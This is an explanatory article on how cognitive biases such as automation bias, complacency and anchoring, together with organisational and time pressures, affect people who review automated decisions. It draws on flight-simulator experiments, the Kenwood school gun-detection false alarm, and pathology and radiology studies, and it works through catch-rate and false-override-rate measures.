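# How cognitive bias, organisation and situational pressure affect human oversight of automated decisions

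## Human oversight of automated decisions and how to measure its quality

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system has decided or proposed, usually before the decision takes effect. Hospitals, lenders, welfare offices and armed forces rely on such checks, and European Union law provides for them. The reviewer can correct the system's mistakes, approve them, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The outcome depends on the reviewer, the employer and the conditions at the moment of decision.

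On 20 October 2025, software that searches camera images for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district runs the software, supplied by Omnilert, on about 9,500 cameras. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and within two minutes three safety officials had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. Under the district's rules, which the East County Times reported in *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, a cancelled alert calls for no further action, and other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. Kenwood's principal, who was one of those other staff, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and, according to The Banner, drew guns on a student who was holding a bag of chips.

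An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or proposes, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. The Kenwood alert was one the system proposed. Overseers are the people who can accept, change or stop an automated decision, and an override is a decision that departs from the automated output. In the Kenwood case, the three officials were the overseers and their cancellation was an override. It makes little difference whether the system formally decides or only recommends. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation amounts to an automated decision once people accept it mainly because a machine produced it.

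At Kenwood, the overseers correctly overrode the alert, but the override failed because the district communicated it poorly. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could lead a user to overlook the later text with the cancellation. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The inspector general accordingly recommended that staff read alerts in the Omnilert app and that the district reconsider how many people receive them.

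### Ways in which overseers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the system's silence, instead of checking other available evidence. The concept comes from flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s and covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a clerk stops a benefit because the system has flagged the claimant, although the payslips in the file show that the claim is sound. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alarm sounds, though the altimeter shows the drift. Under the paper's definition, an error is automation bias only if contrary evidence existed and the overseer could have found it with reasonable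 effort. By this definition the principal's error is a doubtful case, since the cancellation was on the same phone but easy to miss.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that the overseer believes to be reliable. It concerns attention over time, so it can set in before there is a recommendation to follow or reject. Researchers detect it by comparing how many malfunctions people notice when the system does the work and when they do it by hand. Complacency overlaps considerably with automation bias, because a person who has stopped watching will also make omission errors.

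Anchoring is the tendency to judge too close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. It can occur without any trust in machines. An assessor who would have put a risk at 30 out of 100, but first sees a score of 70, may settle on 50 and sincerely believe the estimate is independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as one of the mental shortcuts that contribute to automation bias.

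The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that would have improved the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overconfidence in one's own ability can have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues found only one mention of under-trust among the studies they discuss that treat automation bias as over-trust.

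Selective adherence is harder to spot than either. It means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or preferences. An official who distrusts a certain group might accept every high-risk score for its members but question high-risk scores for everyone else. Across all cases, this official may still follow the system as often as a careful colleague does.

### Weak and strong automation bias

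Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the overseer never consults the contrary evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence, close to complacency. In the strong form, the overseer has seen the contrary evidence, and may even have reached a different conclusion, but follows the output anyway. They regard this as deference, in which the overseer gives the output more authority than his or her own judgment because it comes from a machine.

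Jovchevski and colleagues use an imagined loan officer to answer the objection that the strong form may not exist because people who defer may simply be unsure of themselves. The officer judges an applicant creditworthy, though without much confidence, and then accepts the system's high-risk score. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, and that the applicant's income is irregular in just this way. An unsure person who defers to a system with a good record is being sensible, but low confidence does not excuse this officer, who has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

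In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), players decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose earlier choices they could see. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI system. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

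So the label alone can lead people to go against their own assessment, but this is not always a bias. A person who is right 70% of the time and works with a system that is right 90% of the time will do better by deferring, unless they have a better way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. They will still sometimes give up a correct answer, so a single such case is weak evidence of bias. Repeated deference in cases where the overseer knows the system is weak, as with the loan officer, is much stronger evidence.

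### Bias, organisation and pressure

Three groups of causes determine how well oversight works: cognitive bias, organisational arrangements and situational pressure. Organisational arrangements are what the employer sets, including caseload, targets, authority to override, supervision, order of work, feedback and blame. Situational pressure comes from conditions at the moment of decision, such as little time, high workload, stress or danger. Sterz and colleagues list the technical design of the system as a further group, but much of its influence acts through the other causes, as when an employer chooses a screen that hides what the overseer needs.

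Errors from these different causes can look identical in the records. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. The EDPS points to internal policies and performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, but an observer with only the case files might diagnose automation bias.

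Fear of blame, like a target, can pressure people to follow a system's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors in the United States who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores the risk of prescribing controlled drugs. These doctors risk getting a reputation as overprescribers and, in the worst case, losing their licences. A doctor who follows the recommendations because of that threat may not trust the score at all.

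Each cause of poor oversight needs its own remedy. Training in critical thinking will not help an employee whose manager counts every override as lost time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design and then as one of screen design. It recommends that overseers know they may override, that they practise on outputs known to be wrong, and that overriding should not harm their careers when they have productivity targets to meet. The remedy for situational pressure is usually more time or fewer cases. An error that any reasonable person would make with a few seconds per case is very weak evidence of bias in the person who made it.

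### Catch rate and false-override rate

Over-reliance and unjustified rejection are both errors, so a measure of oversight has to register both. Two rates are enough for a yes/no decision. The catch rate, $c$, is the share of wrong automated outputs that the overseer corrects. The false-override rate, $f$, is the share of correct automated outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. If the system alone is right in a share $a$ of cases, then

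$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)c.$$

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive the review, the second the wrong outputs that the review repairs. Suppose that the system is right 90% of the time, and that the overseer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 decisions:

| | Overseer accepts the output | Overseer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
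| System right (900) | 855 right | 45 wrong |
| System wrong (100) | 60 wrong | 40 right |

The final decision is right in 855 + 40 = 895 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 0.895, compared with 0.900 without review. The overseer corrected 40 of the 100 wrong automated decisions but overturned 45 of the 900 correct ones, which made the results slightly worse.

Oversight raises accuracy only if the errors it repairs outnumber the errors it introduces, that is, if $(1-a)c > af$. Rearranging gives the break-even condition

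$$\frac{c}{f} = \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For $a = 0.90$ the right-hand side is 9, so the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. In the example the ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which is slightly too low. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be correct, and in the example 40 out of 85 were.

The condition becomes harder to meet as systems become more accurate. A ratio of 2.4 is enough for a system that is right 70% of the time, but the required ratio rises to 99 for a system that is right 99% of the time. At that level, even an overseer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they wrongly changed more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

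*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use this theory to study tasks such as finding a faint signal in noise. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones and their readiness to raise an alarm. An overseer who only becomes more suspicious will override more decisions of both kinds, so $c$ and $f$ rise together, and accuracy may rise or fall. To raise $c$ without raising $f$, the overseer needs better information, more skill or more time.

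An overseer who accepts every output has $c = 0$ and $f = 0$, so the final accuracy is exactly $a$. Automation bias can therefore make a review useless, but only overrides can reduce accuracy below $a$. Automation bias can also do harm when the result is compared with what the person would have decided alone, because a wrong output may replace a correct judgement.

### What agreement rates hide

The agreement rate, the share of outputs that an overseer accepts, is easy to measure but does not show how well the overseer tells correct outputs from wrong ones. In the worked example, the overseer accepts 855 + 60 outputs out of 1,000, an agreement rate of 91.5%. An overseer who made the same number of overrides, 85, but only on wrong outputs would have the same agreement rate and a final accuracy of 98.5%. If all 85 overrides were on correct outputs, final accuracy would be 81.5%. A high agreement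 rate is therefore not enough to infer rubber-stamping, or a low one vigilance. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates, and recommends reading them together with the reasons for rejection, the time that reviewers spent and a review of individual cases.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often they switched to it, but neither figure shows whether participants should have followed the advice. The correctness of the final answer can also mislead. If a participant starts with the right answer and then receives correct advice, a right final answer counts as appropriate reliance, even though the participant may have ignored the advice.

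The usual solution is to have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that depend on this order. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. These come closer to measuring the quality of judgement than $c$ and $f$ do, but they require a first answer, which an overseer who sees the output immediately never gives. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople, and half of the studies acknowledge this kind of limitation.

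The catch rate is hard to measure because someone must know which outputs were wrong. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If overseers see only the cases that a system flags, the errors it fails to flag are not counted, so a good catch rate among the alerts can coexist with any number of omission errors. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the resulting choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take considerable resources.

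### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, no matter how serious its consequences are. In Kenwood's school district, fewer than 1% of several thousand alerts since 2023 needed a police response. An official who cancelled every alert without opening it would therefore be right more than 99% of the time, but would also cancel the alert for a real gun.

Costs are easy enough to add. In the worked example the overseer repaired 40 errors and introduced 45. If the average repaired error would have done more than 1.125 times the harm of the average introduced one, the review reduced total harm even though it lowered accuracy. The review itself also costs something. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let $q$ be the probability that an output is correct, $L$ the loss from an error, $k$ the cost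 of a review and $r$ the probability that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the output at once has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$, and reviewing it one of $k + rL$, so review is worthwhile only if

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{k}{L}.$$

Suppose a review costs €5 and leaves an error in 5% of cases. If a mistake costs €50, the threshold is 0.85, and an output that is 90% likely to be correct should go through unchecked. If a mistake costs €500, the threshold rises to 0.94, and the same output should be reviewed. The overseer in the worked example leaves errors in 10.5% of cases, which keeps the threshold below 0.90 however much a mistake costs. The rule assumes that all errors in a given field cost the same, so it has to be adjusted where a false alarm and a missed danger have different costs.

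An average catch rate doesn't show whether oversight is fair either. A rate of 40% could be 70% for one half of the population and 10% for the other. At Kenwood, the inspector general concluded that the software had shown no bias because it considers neither race nor gender. The student is Black, and his grandfather had also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. A finding about the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

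Finally, people may have a claim to a hearing whether or not it changes the result. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to listen to their reasons and answer them, even if the decision was correct. The EDPS holds that organisations using automated decision systems must explain a decision well enough for the person concerned to understand, review and challenge it. *Just AI Governance* treats the objection procedure as a matter of dignity and asks whether a different person really re-examines the case. It also warns against judging the procedure by the number of objections, because people who do not know they may object, or who fear the consequences, will not file any.

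## Flight-simulator experiments on trust in automated aids

Airlines and aviation authorities automated cockpits largely because they attributed many accidents to human error. By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and monitoring the aircraft's systems for faults. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers were partly replacing human errors with new ones. Mosier had already worked on a simulator study of electronic checklists, published in 1992, in which crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down.

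Over about four years, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on what they called automation bias. Early on, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in two groups of participants by making them answerable for their performance (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996). People also miss events when they work without a computer, so missing one while using an automated aid (an omission error) is weak evidence of automation bias unless we know how often people miss the same event unaided.

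### Eighty students and twelve planted failures

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made this comparison in a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds on a desktop computer. They used a joystick throughout to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, a gauge entered its red zone, or three gauges did so at once. The eight flights included 100 such events.

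Half the students had only the gauges and a map. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. They then made the aid fail to announce six events, to test for omission errors, and give six directions that contradicted the gauges or map, to test for commission errors.

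| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong directions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

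Even so, the aid improved performance over the whole session, because its benefit on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. According to the published paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the planted failures but not of all 100 events.

However, the students improved very little on the aid's performance. On average, they responded correctly to 5.64 of its 12 failures, a catch rate of 0.47. They also got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong, a false-override rate of 0.056 if every error counts as an override. The ratio of the catch rate to the false-override rate is 8.3, just above the break-even value of 0.88/0.12 = 7.3. The average student scored 88.67 out of 100, compared with 88 for a student who always followed the aid and made no errors in doing so.

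### Professional pilots and the false fire alarm

Students who take part for course credit have little reason to be careful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), therefore tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known failure, a false warning of an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although five other indicators could have shown them whether there was a fire.

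Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that a pilot would expect in such a situation. This is a problem for investigators who ask overseers what they checked, because a sincere account of a careful check may be reconstructed rather than remembered. A record of which screens the person opened, and when, is better evidence.

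The engine shutdowns alone do not prove excessive trust in computers. Pilots train to respond quickly to fire warnings, and flying on one engine may seem much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire. This explains why a pilot would be ready to act, but not why they would do so without briefly checking the other indicators.

### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Researchers commonly give three explanations for automation bias. The simplest is that people save effort. Checking a gauge takes attention away from other work, while a message from the aid gives an answer at once. Because the aid is usually right, people gradually come to rely on its messages instead of checking, even if they have no special respect for computers.

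Another explanation is that people defer to the machine as an authority and follow it even when it contradicts gauges they have read. In the student experiment, participants who believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors.

People may also share responsibility with the aid as they would with a colleague. People tend to work less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An aid can have the same effect if the overseer sees monitoring as the aid's job. The students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44)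 and more commission errors (0.66). However, they were asked after the flights, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done.

Skitka used written scenarios to find out whether people who make commission errors fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. In one scenario, 70 students read that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of risk and stated reliability. A score of +1 meant always following the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The average score was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. The averages were also close to zero in scenarios about a car (−0.01) and a nuclear power station (0.04).

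Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check, which would make them cases of what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. However, the scenarios gave students both readings and the reliability of each source, with no joystick to distract them. They show that people can weigh a computer fairly against a gauge when someone sets out the conflict for them, but they don't show that pilots do so in flight. The average for the engine scenario also obscures a split between one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the gauges.

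The scenarios also showed a bias towards doing something over doing nothing. In the power-station scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor (0.36), and about as strongly towards the gauges when they indicated a shutdown (−0.38). In the earlier simulator experiments, the aid nearly always recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied that people should do nothing or something else. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action that has little to do with computers.

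### Attention as the common cause

Research on complacency developed alongside this work, in experiments where participants typically monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention moves away from the information needed to check the system.

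In their account, the process begins with a person's readiness to rely on automation, which depends on the person's attitudes, how reliable and consistent the system has been, and how much other work there is. A person who is ready to rely on the system looks at the underlying data less often, or looks but takes in little. Usually this does no harm, because the system is right. Each uneventful hour makes the person readier to rely on it, and they check even less. If the system then fails, the person may make an error of omission or commission. If they notice the failure, they trust the system less and start checking more again.

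The model explains why workload matters. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. In the student experiment, the joystick task always competed with the gauges for attention. Employers create the same competition when they give an overseer a second task.

Attention may not explain every commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss participants who looked at all the information that would have exposed a wrong diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway. On their account, these participants may have looked without really processing what they saw. They may also have understood what they saw and still deferred to the machine, which would be strong automation bias. Eye-tracking alone cannot distinguish between these explanations because it shows where people looked, not what they concluded.

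### When it is rational to check rarely

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention between instruments, objected to inferring complacency from missed failures, because nobody can watch everything. An operator should look often at instruments that change quickly or go wrong often, and only rarely at one that almost never fails. Even an operator who follows the best possible schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable instrument fails. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator looked at the instrument less often than was optimal.

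The student experiment shows how strong this objection is. A gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds and then returned to normal if nobody pressed the button. To be sure of seeing every red gauge, a student had to look at least once every ten seconds, or 400 times over the eight flights. There were 78 gauge events, so about one look in five was useful to a student without the aid. A student with the aid needed to find only the four events it did not announce, so one look in 100 was useful.

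A look, like a review, is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. For an unaided student, looking was worthwhile if missing an event was at least about five times as bad as having to look, but for an aided student, missing one had to be at least 100 times as bad. It was therefore reasonable for aided students to look less often, even though this led them to miss some additional events.

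Two other results count against a purely rational explanation. If aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group. The aided students also underestimated the aid. They thought that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By their own estimate they had more reason to check than they really did. Students who thought that the aid gave wrong directions more often did make fewer errors, as one would expect if people adjusted their checking to the risk. (One sentence in Skitka's report states the opposite, but her table of correlations does not support it.)

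The objection is much weaker for commission errors. An overseer has to keep looking to catch faults that the aid doesn't report, while a recommendation shows when and where to look. In the student experiment, 6 of the aid's 94 directions were wrong, and one look at the gauge or map was enough to expose a wrong one. A mistake in the false-fire case was much more serious, since the pilot might lose a healthy engine. A pilot who misses an unreported fault during a busy descent may be monitoring rationally, but it is hard to see how that could be true of one who shuts down an engine without looking at the other indicators.

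### Accountability, crewmates and training

If people check too little because they have handed over responsibility, making them accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Accountability for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions reduced automation bias, measured by omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not bring the same improvement. This makes sense, because checking takes time, and people who must justify delays have another reason to skip it.

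The same paper attributes omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors both to failing to consider other information and to believing that the aid has better judgement. It therefore gives the aid's authority a larger role than Skitka's scenarios did.

Accountability was less successful with professionals. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on pilots' performance, perhaps because professional pilots already answer for their flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and the experiment had not controlled who felt accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

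Aviation's traditional safeguard is a second person. Skitka tested this safeguard with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring. The pilot also handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many omission errors and as many commission errors as the students who worked alone. Across all conditions, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Skitka (2000) published the same finding in *Automation bias and errors*.

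The experiment shows that adding a busy colleague who shares responsibility may not help. A second person might do better if they only checked the aid, or if they formed a judgement before seeing its output. A parallel study at NASA Ames also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it did not test pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

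The student experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Students who were told they could verify the aid's directions against the gauges and map made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those who were told they must verify every direction averaged 3.31. A third group was given the same order, but was also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids and what omission and commission errors are. This group averaged 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with each direction, but this made no difference.

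None of the instructions reduced omission errors, probably because a direction from the aid reminds trained people to check, but they get no reminder when the aid is silent. To avoid omission errors, the students had to keep watching the gauges for over half an hour while doing other work, and knowing about the problem did not increase the attention they had available. Training reduced commission errors, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions.

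### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In these experiments people had the skill to interpret the evidence but often did not use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described a danger that develops more slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial process control. She argues that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the parts that the designers do not know how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

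People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over some of the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Competence is also a problem, because designers install a computer to make certain decisions better or faster than a person can, and then ask the person to judge whether it is making them well.

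Taking over is harder still, because physical skills deteriorate and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people do not use them. An operator who has only been watching a process, rather than controlling it by hand, may also have to work out during an emergency what it has been doing over the last few minutes. The system is most likely to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in routine work but has had less practice.

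Later research on pilots supports part of this argument. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. In the underlying simulator study, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues found that the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the mental skills an overseer needs to notice that a computer is wrong, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

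Bainbridge also warned that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors won't have it. She recommended that operators practise regularly, either by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or by using simulators, though they cannot use a simulator to rehearse faults nobody has foreseen. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most investment in training.

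## Doctors working with AI advice

Doctors have far more training than the students in the flight experiments, but the evidence they judge is often harder to read than a gauge. A pathologist, who examines diseased tissue, may look at a slice of a tumour and estimate what percentage of its cells are cancerous. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only on samples with enough cancer cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%, and a sample below that level can give a false negative.

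Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants first estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an estimate from a real AI cell-detection model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

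The AI estimates reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### Abandoned judgements and shifted estimates

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias at the 25% threshold. They counted a case if the expert had first placed the sample on the correct side of the threshold, the AI estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert then moved to the wrong side too. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or 7%. In 29 other cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. The advice therefore caused more errors at the threshold than it corrected, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. For example, if the true figure is 26% and an expert moves from 40% to 24%, the error shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the sample is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

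They measured anchoring separately, by calculating the weights of the expert's own earlier estimate (0.55) and the AI's estimate (0.44) in the expert's final estimate. An expert who had said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up near 29% (ignoring the small constant in the model), crossing the threshold without adopting the AI's figure.

A weight of 0.44 does not necessarily indicate bias, because the best way to combine two independent, equally accurate estimates is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The stronger sign of bias is that the experts also moved towards AI estimates that were worse than their own. They moved towards these less than towards better ones, so they could tell good advice from bad, but only partly.

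The 7% figure has two weaknesses. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who says 27% one week might say 23% a fortnight later with no advice. The figure also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so those 12 are 10% of the readings in which it could have misled them. Much of the gap between 7% and 0.2% may come from the accuracy of the two systems, and very little from the vigilance of the doctors.

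### What time pressure changes

Experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. The countdown increased the AI's influence, raising its weight from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. When experts abandoned a correct judgement, their final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be chance.

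Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that participants under time pressure depended more on an automated aid when searching for targets in a simulated drone task. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

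Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Those with five seconds were less accurate than those with ten (83.7% against 90.4%), but they did not depend more on the automated aid. Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

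Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. Their own task was also fairly easy, and their aid was right only 85% of the time. These differences explain much of the disagreement between the results. Relying on an aid improves accuracy when time pressure pushes a person's own accuracy below the aid's. With ten seconds, the screeners were about five percentage points more accurate than the aid. With five seconds, they were about one point less accurate, so following it would have helped them very little.

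The kind of answer people give also affects whether researchers can detect the AI's influence. A pathologist can move an estimate slightly towards the AI's, and researchers can detect that shift with a statistical model. A luggage screener can only answer yes or no, so a small increase in the machine's influence shows only if it changes the answer. This would also explain why the countdown in the pathology experiment increased the weight pathologists gave the AI's estimates but didn't change the number of reversals.

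The order of the steps may also matter. In luggage-screening experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, time pressure lowered people's performance when they saw the aid's advice first, but not when they inspected the image first.

None of these countdowns closely resembles the time pressure of a hospital shift. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of specimens waiting, and can decide which ones to spend longer on. An experiment with a timer on every image removes that choice.

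### Radiologists who trusted too much and too little

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

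| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. They would probably have made some of these errors without the suggestions.

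In the pathology experiment, too, people with more experience gave the AI less weight. This protects doctors against bad advice but can also lead them to ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They showed professional radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

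Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees.

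Doctors followed bad advice in the mammography experiment but underused good advice in the chest X-ray experiment, and differences between the experiments could explain this. Radiologists reading mammograms could simply accept the suggested category, while those reading chest X-rays had to combine a probability with everything else they knew. The mammography experiment also planted errors in 30% of its main cases, which gave doctors many more chances to follow bad advice. The same person could also make both mistakes, by giving good predictions too little weight on average and still failing to notice the bad ones.

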